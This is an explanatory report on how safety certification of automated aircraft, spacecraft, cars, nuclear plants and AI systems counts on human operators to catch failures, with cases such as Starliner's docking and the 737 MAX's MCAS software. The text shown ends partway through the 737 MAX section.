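# Human operators as compensation for brittle automation, and the certification assumption behind it

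## What is the assumption, and where was it written down?

Automated equipment on aircraft, drones, ground robots and spacecraft often copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee, a weakness engineers call brittleness. The authorities that approve these machines have commonly tolerated some brittleness on the assumption that a human operator, on board or remote, will notice the failure and correct it. A Pentagon working group wrote this assumption down in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015). The group predicted that the assumption would become harder to rely on as machines grew less predictable and their contact with operators more intermittent.

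One rescue of this kind took place in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner spacecraft approached the International Space Station with two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. The flight was meant to certify the craft for regular crew rotations, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Starliner's remarkable journey and the human factors of NASA missions* (2025). Starliner was supposed to dock by itself, but its fault-detection software began shutting off thrusters, most probably because oxidizer was not flowing to them properly, and Wilmore took manual control. Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station* includes Wilmore's account. With two thrusters gone, the crew would ordinarily have had to abort, but NASA waived the rule. Two more thrusters then failed, and Wilmore no longer had full control of the craft's six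 degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about them). Ground controllers asked Wilmore to give up control so they could reset the thrusters remotely. NASA's investigators found that five thrusters had shut off and four were brought back, which was enough to dock, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

Shutting off one faulty thruster is a reasonable programmed response, but five such shutoffs during one approach left a crewed vehicle without full control, and people had to decide to switch thrusters back on. Crew and controllers did what operators are assumed to do. Yet NASA later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Anyone deciding on certification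 after such a flight must judge whether the rescue is evidence that the whole system works, people included, or evidence that the machine does not.

### Terms

The 2015 working group defined brittleness as software's inability to cope with errors or new situations while it runs. Starliner's trouble began in valves and propellant, so a wider definition that includes hardware is more useful. In this sense, a system is brittle if it cannot cope with errors or situations it was not designed for.

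The group uses "automation" for machine action limited to predetermined responses in well-defined tasks, and "autonomy" for a system's capacity to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Everyday usage is looser. Reporters who write that Starliner was to dock "autonomously" are describing automation in this sense. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) often uses "autonomy" the same way. It counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, including automatic landing and flight along preset waypoints, so much of its criticism of brittle "autonomous" technology concerns automation.

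An operator who is not on board can control or assist a vehicle in several ways. In a remotely piloted system, a person elsewhere gives the commands, but automation often handles much of the basic control. For example, it may keep a drone stable while the pilot only sets the route. Teleoperation is continuous control of a distant machine through a communication link, as when a soldier steers a robot toward a roadside bomb. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself while a distant person gives it advice or permission. All three need a connection. A lost link is a failure of the connection through which the operator commands or monitors the vehicle. A denied environment is one where jamming, obstruction or something else makes communication or satellite navigation unavailable.

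Certification is an authority's formal acknowledgment that a system meets specified requirements. It follows verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose. In the US military, the results go to a certification board and then to a senior official, the milestone decision authority, who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The assumption about operators matters most at this step, because the official can accept a risk that testing has not removed if a person is likely to catch the failure. Safety analysts call the resulting reduction in assessed risk "credit for operator action."

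### The 2015 strategy

In April 2011, the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priorities for science and technology investment. A working group on testing, with members from the Air Force, Navy and Army research laboratories and several test centers, became fully active in 2014. Its strategy was a research plan and could not change certification rules. The group listed four challenges, six gaps in existing practice and five research goals. The assumption about operators appears in Gaps 4 and 5.

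Under Gap 4, the group wrote that the burden of deciding under uncertainty currently falls solely on human operators, and that "certification, acceptance, and risk mitigation often assume the human operator can compensate" for brittleness. The group applied this to crewed, remotely piloted and teleoperated systems alike. The gap's heading, "Lack of Human Operator Reliance to Compensate for Brittleness," is confusing because, read literally, it means the opposite, that people rely on operators too little. All six headings begin with "Lack of," followed by something that testers need, such as verifiable requirements or test facilities. Most likely, the group worded this heading to match the others and meant that it will no longer be possible to rely on operators as before.

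The group gave two reasons for expecting that loss. Systems were moving from fairly predictable automated behavior to complex autonomous behavior that is harder to predict. They were also moving into denied environments, where they would have only intermittent contact with people. Either change makes it harder for an operator to understand what the system has decided and to respond appropriately. Either problem can also occur without the other, since a drone that behaves predictably can still lose its link.

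Gap 5 concerns what happens after a system enters service. The group wrote that current automated systems depend on human oversight for safe operation, with the operator as "the ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism for brittle automation." In these three roles, the operator has to detect that something is wrong, stop the system, and bring it back to a safe state. For an aircraft in flight or a spacecraft near a station, recovery is usually much harder than stopping.

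The proposed responses also differ. For Gap 4, the group wanted verification and validation to account for the operator, including the interface, the limits of human performance and the training operators need. For Gap 5, it wanted engineers to keep adaptive software within set bounds. This led to its research goal on run-time assurance, in which an automatic monitor switches to a trusted backup before the system crosses a safety limit. Neither proposal removes the operator; the group objected to relying *solely* on operators for monitoring and recovery.

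The strategy is not quite consistent about how thorough certification testing is. One passage describes current certification as exhaustive, with simulations and tests that exercise every possible operational situation. Another calls it a "misguided assumption" that existing software is tested exhaustively or is free of defects. Only the second description makes sense of Gaps 4 and 5, because if tests covered everything, nothing would be left for an operator to catch and certification would not need one.

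The group also saw a difficulty with autonomy, which is itself a proposed cure for brittleness. Adaptive software might cope with conditions that today's automation can't handle, but someone would have to assure its behavior across countless conditions. An operator may be able to learn where a rigid machine tends to fail, but an adaptive machine's failures might be harder to recover from, even if they are less frequent, because they need not resemble one another.

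The strategy is limited as evidence. It gives no data on how often operators succeed or fail. It cites nothing for the claim in Gap 4 about what certification assumes, and it cites a news article from the Army's website for the sentence on the monitor, kill switch and recovery mechanism. It does show that people responsible for military testing believed their field worked this way. Its forecast seems plausible, but it rests on reasoning and needs support from other sources.

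### Where the brittleness and the reliance came from

The Defense Science Board task force had already explained part of the mechanism. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations that its designers understood or modeled completely. Optimizing for those situations makes results in them more precise but can leave the system less able to adapt to surprises. The task force called this a trade between optimality and resilience, and listed "increased brittleness" as the unintended consequence.

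Efficient planning software has a related weakness. It saves computation by relying on expectations about the world, and those expectations can prevent it from detecting that the world has changed. The software then continues with a plan that no longer fits. An operator who waits for a warning may never get one, because the software has detected nothing wrong.

Commanders can make matters worse by using up whatever margin a new capability provides. The task force's example was the military drone fleet. Planners had expected 20 "orbits" (continuous patrols) for reconnaissance and target-finding. Demand grew to 85 orbits, around the clock and with a broader task, which exceeded the capacity designers had planned for. It was then not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. That number only loosely measures compensation for brittleness, since rising demand accounts for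 some of it. Elsewhere, the task force said more directly that units had needed additional staff to work around the systems' limitations, and that the military had compensated for its drones' problems with "an extraordinary level of manning and sustainment investments."

According to the task force, no unmanned autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before its release to the field. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created urgent demand, so commanders received prototypes, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. In these cases, no certification board had reviewed the assumption that operators would cope.

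The record of that period offers some support for relying on operators. The task force reported that accident rates for most unmanned aircraft had come to match those of crewed aircraft, and credited better technology, experience and revised procedures. But it also noted that most of this experience came from benign threat environments, where the United States had unchallenged control of the air, and it named jamming among the vulnerabilities that developers and operators still had to consider. The record is therefore little evidence of how operations would go if an enemy seriously contested the links to the aircraft.

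The task force held that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree and that the best results come from people and machines working together. It did not see human involvement as a flaw to engineer away. It objected that programs had concentrated on making the machine more capable, neglected the interface and the division of work, and left staff to fill the gaps. On this view, designers can reasonably rely on operators if they plan for it and give them the means, but it is dangerous to leave operators whatever work remains once the machine is finished.

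Civil aviation came to rely on human operators in a similar but more orderly way. In *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a National Research Council committee observed that human operators supplied nearly all of the system's intelligence in twentieth-century aviation. Authorities could therefore assess the aircraft's fitness to fly separately from the crew's fitness to fly it, because the two sets of standards were mostly independent. The 2015 working group quoted this passage when discussing Gap 4.

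Assessing the aircraft and the crew separately works less well once the machine makes some of the decisions. Whether a particular pilot can rescue a particular machine from a bad decision depends on both, and separate assessments can miss it. The National Research Council committee concluded that even a successful method for checking intelligent software would leave this problem unsolved, and that the total system, including people, "requires another approach." It also warned designers against dividing the work so that the human becomes the ultimate fail-safe when the autonomous parts fail.

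The committee had evidence that civil aviation already relied on such rescues. It quoted a 2013 report by a Federal Aviation Administration working group on cockpit automation, which found that pilots frequently reduce safety risks in flight and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation." The working group also found that pilots sometimes trust automation too much and hesitate to intervene. Pilots may prevent many accidents and still be an unreliable defense against certain kinds of failure, and an overall safety record will not show which kinds.

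### What has to be true for the operator to succeed

The Defense Science Board's later *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) set the standard that people or other machines should be able to tell easily whether a system in service is operating "within its envelope of competence," and that somebody should be able to act if it is not. The study also listed rapid decisions and intermittent communications among the problems that autonomy helps to solve. This is awkward for the assumption, because the military most wants autonomy where time is short and the connection is poor, and an operator can do least in those conditions.

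"The operator will compensate" is really several claims at once. It breaks down into six conditions, each a factual matter that experiments, accident investigations or operating records can test:

1. The operator must notice the failure. Some failures trigger an alarm. The National Research Council committee pointed out that conventional automated flight systems sometimes fail gradually, without obvious indications, which makes it hard for the crew to detect the fault and get ready to take over.

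2. The operator must understand the failure well enough to choose a remedy. Knowing that a thruster has stopped is different from knowing whether it is safe to restart. Pilots who have lost track of which mode their automation is in may see every instrument correctly and still misjudge what the aircraft will do next.

3. There must be enough time. The relevant quantity is takeover time, which runs from the request or need for human control to the person's first effective action. Even that is only the start of a recovery. The machine has to remain recoverable for as long as the whole response takes, and that margin depends on the vehicle and the situation as much as on the person.

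4. The link and the controls must work. A pilot on board needs no radio link to reach the controls, but the controls may have lost their effect, as Wilmore's partly had. A remote operator needs a connection that carries information one way and commands the other, and the fault or attack that causes the emergency may also cut the connection.

5. The operator must have attention to spare. Small military drones often had a crew of two in 2012, one to fly and one to watch the video. The Defense Science Board task force suggested that existing technology could replace them with a single part-time operator responsible for several aircraft. That would save a good deal of labor. It would also mean that when one aircraft got into trouble, the only person able to help might be looking at another.

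6. The operator must act correctly. People who seldom fly by hand lose the skill, and the National Research Council committee noted that over-reliance and lost proficiency can each make operators reluctant to take control even when the automation is clearly faulty. Correct action can also mean departing from a procedure, as NASA did when it waived its rule on aborting the docking, and training for that kind of judgment is harder than training for a checklist.

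A rescue generally needs all six conditions in the same episode, so modest weaknesses compound. If, for illustration, each condition held 90 percent of the time given that the earlier ones had held, all six would hold in about 53 percent of cases (0.9 to the sixth power). For 99 percent of rescues to succeed, each condition would have to hold more than 99.8 percent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic where people get a second chance, for instance when a colleague spots what the operator missed. It can be too optimistic if the percentages come from routine operations, because jamming, bad weather or a cascade of faults can undermine several conditions at once.

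## How do safety rules count on a human operator?

Safety analysts can credit the operator when they calculate an accident rate. If a machine fails dangerously at a rate f, and its operator prevents a share R of those failures from becoming accidents, the assessed accident rate is f × (1 − R). For example, a fleet might suffer ten dangerous failures per million operating hours, while its regulator tolerates 0.1 accidents per million hours.

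| Share rescued (R) | Accidents per million hours, given 10 failures | Failures per million hours the regulator could allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 |

An operator who rescues 90 percent of failures lets through ten times as many accidents as one who rescues 99 percent. The last column shows how much a developer gains from this credit. With R at 0.99, the machine can fail fifty times as often as it could with R at 0.5 and still pass.

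R is an average over a particular set of failures, so it can change when the machine changes. Suppose that of every 1,000 failures, 900 are easy and operators rescue 99 percent of them, while 100 are hard and operators rescue half. That makes 9 + 50 = 59 accidents, and R is about 0.94. If engineers then eliminate all the easy failures, an analyst who keeps the old R will predict about 6 accidents from the remaining 100 failures, but there will be 50. Engineers often start by fixing the failures they understand best, and operators may understand those best too, so an R measured on last year's machine can overstate the share of failures that operators will rescue on this year's.

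The formula also leaves out accidents that operators cause, for example by shutting down a healthy engine. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three research workshops, warns that coordination between a system and its operator may itself add dangerous failures. A fuller formula would be f × (1 − R) + h, where h is the rate of accidents that operators' interventions cause.

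Sometimes the operator's readiness is part of the system's definition, so R never appears as a number. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale of seven levels of autonomy. At three of them, the operator must be ready to take control, either at any moment or on request. A developer who places a product at one of these levels has assumed a ready operator before analyzing any hazards.

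In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly recommend that engineers first analyze a system without its pure safety features, which include any operator who is there only for safety. In the formula's terms, this means establishing f before claiming any R. They accept that a person standing by can work as a safety function, but they want developers to argue that the person will perform it reliably, and they warn against answering every hazard with "the operator will prevent that".

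### Controllability in road vehicles

The clearest formal version of operator credit is in ISO 26262, the international standard for protecting road vehicles against faults in their electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards a fault could cause and the driving situations in which it could occur. They then rate each combination on three scales, which Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce:

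- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, the chance of being in the driving situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

In controllability class C1, at least 99 percent of drivers can usually avoid harm. C2 means at least 90 percent, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains, and C3 means fewer than 90 percent. These percentages are values of R, and the two thresholds match the first two rows of the table above.

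The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the system. The levels run from A up to D, and a grade below A, called QM, requires only ordinary quality management. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the highest sum of the three ratings, 10, gives ASIL D. In the rest of the table, a sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Each step in the controllability rating therefore changes the required level by exactly one wherever the result is above QM. For example, a hazard rated S3 and E4 requires ASIL B if controllability is C1, ASIL C if it is C2 and ASIL D if it is C3.

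These levels affect hardware as well as paperwork. The standard's suggested ceiling for random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal is 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and 10⁻⁷ at levels C and B. Moving a hazard from C3 to C2 therefore allows ten times as many such failures, roughly as the formula would suggest. Moving it on to C1 relaxes the development methods but does not change the ceiling.

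Brewer and colleagues, working for the US road safety regulator, applied the method to a system that keeps a car centered in its lane. They considered 48 driving situations and gave each hazard the highest ASIL it received in any of them. One hazard was the system disengaging without warning. In a car that also controls its own speed while the driver monitors it (Level 2 automation), they rated this hazard B if the driver was engaged and D if not. Only one combination of severity, exposure and controllability gives D, so if severity and exposure stayed the same, they must have rated controllability C1 or better for engaged drivers in the situation that gave D. In the standard's terms, they assumed that at least 99 percent of attentive drivers would keep control.

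They gave attentive drivers credit for handling a system that stopped steering, but not for handling one that actively steered the car out of its lane. They rated the second hazard level D even with an engaged driver, which implies that fewer than 90 percent of drivers could control it in the worst situation.

The study also shows that a component's safety can depend on the driver even when nobody thinks of the component as automated. If the motor in a power steering system fails, a common remedy is to switch off the assistance in a controlled way, warn the driver and leave the driver to steer. This is a reasonable safe state for an ordinary car. Brewer and colleagues concluded that it may no longer be viable when lane-centering software relies on the same motor and the driver isn't engaged, unless something else can steer until the driver takes over. A supplier may therefore have certified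 the steering on the assumption that the driver would be engaged, which stopped being true when another company added automation.

Controllability is simpler to rate when there is no driver. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle needs no driver within its operating limits, so Brewer and colleagues rated it C3 throughout. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise conclude that the existing classes cannot apply directly to such vehicles. A C3 rating at least errs on the side of safety, because the system must be approved without counting on a driver's help. Rating is harder when driver and machine share control, and Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, found that engineers need to re-examine controllability in these cases.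 Brewer and colleagues' two columns for Level 2 are a crude way to do so, because real drivers move between the columns during a single trip.

### Software control in US military systems

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, handles the same question differently. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which contains the standard, treats this approach as insufficient for software because historical data cannot give the probability that a particular software function will fail. For software, engineers instead combine severity with the degree of control the software has to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

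| Software control category | Index if a mishap would be catastrophic | Index if it would be critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no planned opportunity to detect a failure and intervene | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: time for independent safeguards to intervene, or a display on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: several independent safeguards, including for commands that another party must complete | 2 | 3 |
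| 4. Influential: information for an operator's decisions, with no action needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability and losses of at least $10 million, among other outcomes. "Critical" covers lesser harm, such as permanent partial disability. At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, index 3 also drops the design analysis, and index 4 leaves only safety-specific testing.

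Under the military categories, giving an operator time to step in moves software from category 1 to category 2. If a software failure could kill someone, that move doesn't reduce the required work, and the designers must reach category 3, with several independent safeguards, to skip the code analysis. If the worst outcome is only critical, category 2 is enough. ISO 26262 allows a much larger reduction, since the driver's assumed ability to avoid harm can take a potentially fatal hazard from level D to level B. The comparison is rough because the two scales govern different kinds of work, and because the intervening party in the military categories may be another machine.

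The standard also lists five kinds of remedy from most to least effective, with procedures and training in last place alongside signs and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying on this last group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Training and warnings can never justify classifying a hazard as eliminated. Programs must also validate the effectiveness of every remedy they select, but they may do this by analysis or inspection, without a trial involving operators.

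This is in tension with the 2015 working group's statement that certification often assumes operators can compensate for brittleness. The military's own 2012 rulebook permits that assumption but discourages relying on it. The working group may have been describing what programs did in practice, or what officials accepted once better remedies proved too expensive.

One definition in the standard also seems to contain a mistake. For category 2 displays, it assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time an operator needs to respond. Taken literally, this means the operator never has time to spare. The drafters probably meant that the response takes no longer than the time available.

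GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, dated September 27, 2023, as the current version of the 2012 text. A 2024 briefing to the NDIA, a US defense industry association, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision F would follow if the responsible bodies recommended and approved it. A supplement issued by the Department of the Air Force (2026) on May 1 still cites MIL-STD-882E.

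### Crew response in aviation

Section 1309 of the airworthiness standards is the key US and European rule for large passenger aircraft. Engineers classify each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew, and the classification sets how often the condition may occur. A "major" condition significantly reduces safety margins or increases crew workload, and should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). In a "hazardous" condition, the workload may be so great that the crew cannot be relied on to perform accurately or completely, and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A "catastrophic" condition would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, and the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

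The crew's expected response helps determine a failure's severity class. For example, a fault might slowly push an aircraft's nose down. If analysts expect the pilots to recognize it and switch off the faulty system, the fault is classed as major, because it only adds some work and reduces the safety margin. If they expect no effective response, the same fault is catastrophic. The assumption about the pilots therefore raises the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. To keep the accident rate at 10⁻⁹ with failures at 10⁻⁵, R, the probability that the crew responds effectively, would have to be at least 0.9999. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX relied on a pilot response of this kind, but two crews did not respond as assumed.

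Analysts don't normally calculate that R. In its guidance on the rule, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. Evaluators instead ask whether the crew will have the information they need, whether the task would interfere with other safety tasks, and whether it demands exceptional skill or strength. If they find the task reasonable, analysts may set the probability that the crew will perform it correctly at one.

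Evaluators can use flight tests, simulators and service experience to judge a task, and can reject tasks that only an exceptional pilot could manage. They also work within a system that licenses and retrains pilots. US Navy flight clearances, for instance, presume a qualified pilot. But once a task passes, the safety calculation leaves out the remaining chance that a crew will get it wrong. An evaluator might well find a task reasonable even if one crew in a hundred would get it wrong, a failure rate a hundred times too high for the example above.

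### Time margins in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators pay much more attention to time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing plant designs covers manual actions that would back up a digital protection system if its software failed. To get credit for such an action, an applicant must estimate the time available and the time required. The time available runs from the start of the event until the plant would pass a safety limit, and comes from models of the plant's physics. The time required covers everything the crew must do, including noticing the problem, diagnosing it and carrying out the remedy, and comes from a step-by-step analysis of the task.

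An operator action gets credit only if the time available exceeds the time the crew needs by enough to cover the uncertainty in both. Suppose the plant would reach its limit after 40 minutes, and a crew needs 3 minutes to recognize the event, 8 to diagnose it and 7 to act. The margin is 40 − 18 = 22 minutes. Under the commission's guidance, margins below about 30 minutes get closer review, so this one would too. The applicant must then check the estimates, eventually with actual crews in a realistic simulator, and have a way to confirm that the action stays feasible over the life of the plant. A related American Nuclear Society standard, ANS-58.8, sets minimum response times that designers use to decide whether people may perform a safety action or it must be automated.

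The same test would be hard to pass for a driver using the lane-centering system. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane has 0.9 meters to spare on each side, so if it drifts sideways at half a meter per second, it starts to leave the lane in 1.8 seconds. Brewer and colleagues cite one study in which a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, and others suggesting that a driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. The driver would just about qualify for credit if the response took 0.7 seconds, but if it took 10, the designers would have to provide an automatic response instead.

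The nuclear method also has weaknesses. Crews in a validation exercise know that something is about to happen, so they probably notice it sooner than they otherwise would. Alexander and colleagues describe a "control-room problem" in the nuclear and chemical industries, where operators struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods and then have to intervene without enough understanding or practice. A generous time margin helps operators who are slow to start, but it helps less when a crew has misdiagnosed the event and is confidently doing the wrong thing. Reactor designers can also often give people tens of minutes before they must act, which designers of cars and low-flying drones usually can't do.

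### A legal duty of oversight

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

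- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

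The list closely resembles the monitor and kill-switch roles that the 2015 working group described. It goes further than many technical rules by naming a psychological weakness of the overseer and requiring designers to address it. A separate article requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires providers to enable effective oversight, but it sets no minimum R, no time limit, and no way to measure how often overseers succeed. Technical standards may eventually fill these gaps. A duty to stop the system safely also assumes that a safe stop exists, which is easier to arrange for software that screens job applications than for anything moving fast.

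The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in late July. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in products that already have their own EU safety legislation (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Both dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

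Even then, it will have limited effect on vehicles. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 applies to cars and civil drones only indirectly, through the European Commission, which must take it into account when writing AI rules under vehicle and aviation law.

### Evidence or judgment

Of these regimes, only the nuclear one routinely requires the people who would have to act to demonstrate the action before it is credited. The others leave more room for judgment. Under ISO 26262, engineers must base their controllability estimates on a "defined rationale," but Ellims and Monkhouse (2018) complain in *Agonising Over ASILS* that it is unclear how to build the evidence for one.

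An informative annex to the standard describes a test for class C2. If 20 drivers all cope with a simulated fault, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 85 percent of drivers would, and the annex accepts this as adequate support for a class that nominally means 90 percent. For C1, the annex says a test might not be feasible because it would need too many people. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of drivers succeed, a developer would need 299 drivers in a row without a failure. Showing the 0.9999 in the aviation example would take about 30,000. The largest credits are therefore the hardest to test, and developers have to rely on judgment instead.

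Researchers can still get good evidence on narrow questions. Ellims and Monkhouse worked for Protean Electric, which makes electric motors that fit inside a car's wheels. A fault in one motor can suddenly turn the car to one side, and they needed to know whether drivers would correct the turn. Earlier experiments with steering faults had found that drivers responded within about 0.2 seconds, too fast for deliberate thought. The company then injected motor faults into a test car and estimated reaction times in 89 runs. Most were within half a second, as expected of a reflex, and the size of the fault made no significant difference. In one recorded run, the driver began correcting after about 0.2 seconds and had finished by 0.5.

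This supports a high rating for a small, sudden swerve, which feels like a gust of wind that drivers have learned to correct without thinking. It doesn't support one for faults that require a decision. In the studies Ellims and Monkhouse reviewed, braking reaction times ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than 4, and some drivers in emergencies didn't brake at all. They concluded that after the first half second, nobody can be certain what a driver will do. A small change in the fault can move the response from reflex to deliberation, so "drivers can control it" shouldn't be treated as a general fact about drivers.

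They also point out that engineers have little room to adjust severity or exposure once they have fixed the hazard and the driving situation, so they influence the assessed risk mainly through controllability. An engineer can improve controllability by limiting how hard a faulty motor can pull, which makes the car safer, but an engineer under pressure can also assume a better driver, which changes only the assessment.

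### Why credit operators at all

A regulator who avoided these difficulties by setting R to zero everywhere would overstate the risk of systems that have competent operators, because operators do prevent accidents. Ellims and Monkhouse note that accident statistics are biased because they leave out every emergency that a driver handled successfully. The same bias affects most records of human performance and makes operators look worse than they are. With R at zero, a manufacturer would also have to make every potentially fatal fault as rare as a fatal accident should be. Some useful machines could never meet that standard, and others could meet it only with extra layers of automatic protection, each of which can fail or misfire.

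Alexander and colleagues also argue that following a procedure takes interpretation and judgment, though engineers often picture operators as simply following procedures, some better than others. Some safety researchers believe that complex systems stay safe only because people improvise in ways no procedure covers. If so, an analysis that counts only the planned interventions will understate what is lost when the operator leaves. Part of Alexander and colleagues' argument relied on how specialized AI was at the time, and that part is weaker now that AI systems are far more general. It's still hard to know in advance which human contributions a replacement would have to reproduce.

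Crediting the operator explicitly in a safety case also helps regulators protect the role. If the case depends on an operator responding within ten seconds, a regulator can ask for the training, staffing and alarms that make that response time realistic, and can withdraw approval if they lapse. When the analysis leaves the operator out, a manager looking for savings could cut the post without changing any figure in the safety case.

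Credit for a machine also requires evidence. Shinde and colleagues propose that driverless vehicles should earn credit for "transferability," the ability to hand control to a backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe state in time. They distinguish the capability claimed at the design stage from the capability that tests support under particular conditions. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the shoulder cannot do so when the shoulder is blocked. On their four-step scale, a shortfall of one step means that the developer must qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the vehicle operates. A shortfall of two or more steps makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless the design or the permitted conditions change. They would also rate the backup on the lower confidence bound of its success rate, and reject any claim that omits the type of fault, the time limit, the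 definition of failure or the sample size. Developers could report an operator's R in the same form, giving the number of operators tested and the conditions in which they succeeded.

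## What went wrong with the pilot response assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX?

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, software reacting to one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered unwanted activation of this software before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, and written down how it expected pilots to respond. Investigators could therefore compare this assumption with recordings of what the crews did.

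### One sensor, repeated commands

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots move the same surface with switches on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it means they don't have to push or pull constantly on the control column.

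*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how the FAA came to approve the design. According to the report, MCAS moved the nose down when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor's angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds later. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger repeated commands, because trimming the nose back up, the natural correction, set up the next one.

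The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. At first MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in fast maneuvers that airline pilots rarely fly. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

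### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and as "hazardous," with a probability limit a hundred times stricter, in rarer maneuvers outside it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains that for the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range. This allowed the failure itself to occur once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as under the "major" rating. The panel thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

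The "major" rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognize a movement they did not command and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
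- Pilots follow the procedures they have memorized for the failure.

If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected the crew to recognize a "runaway stabilizer." The procedure includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, then trimming by hand with a wheel.

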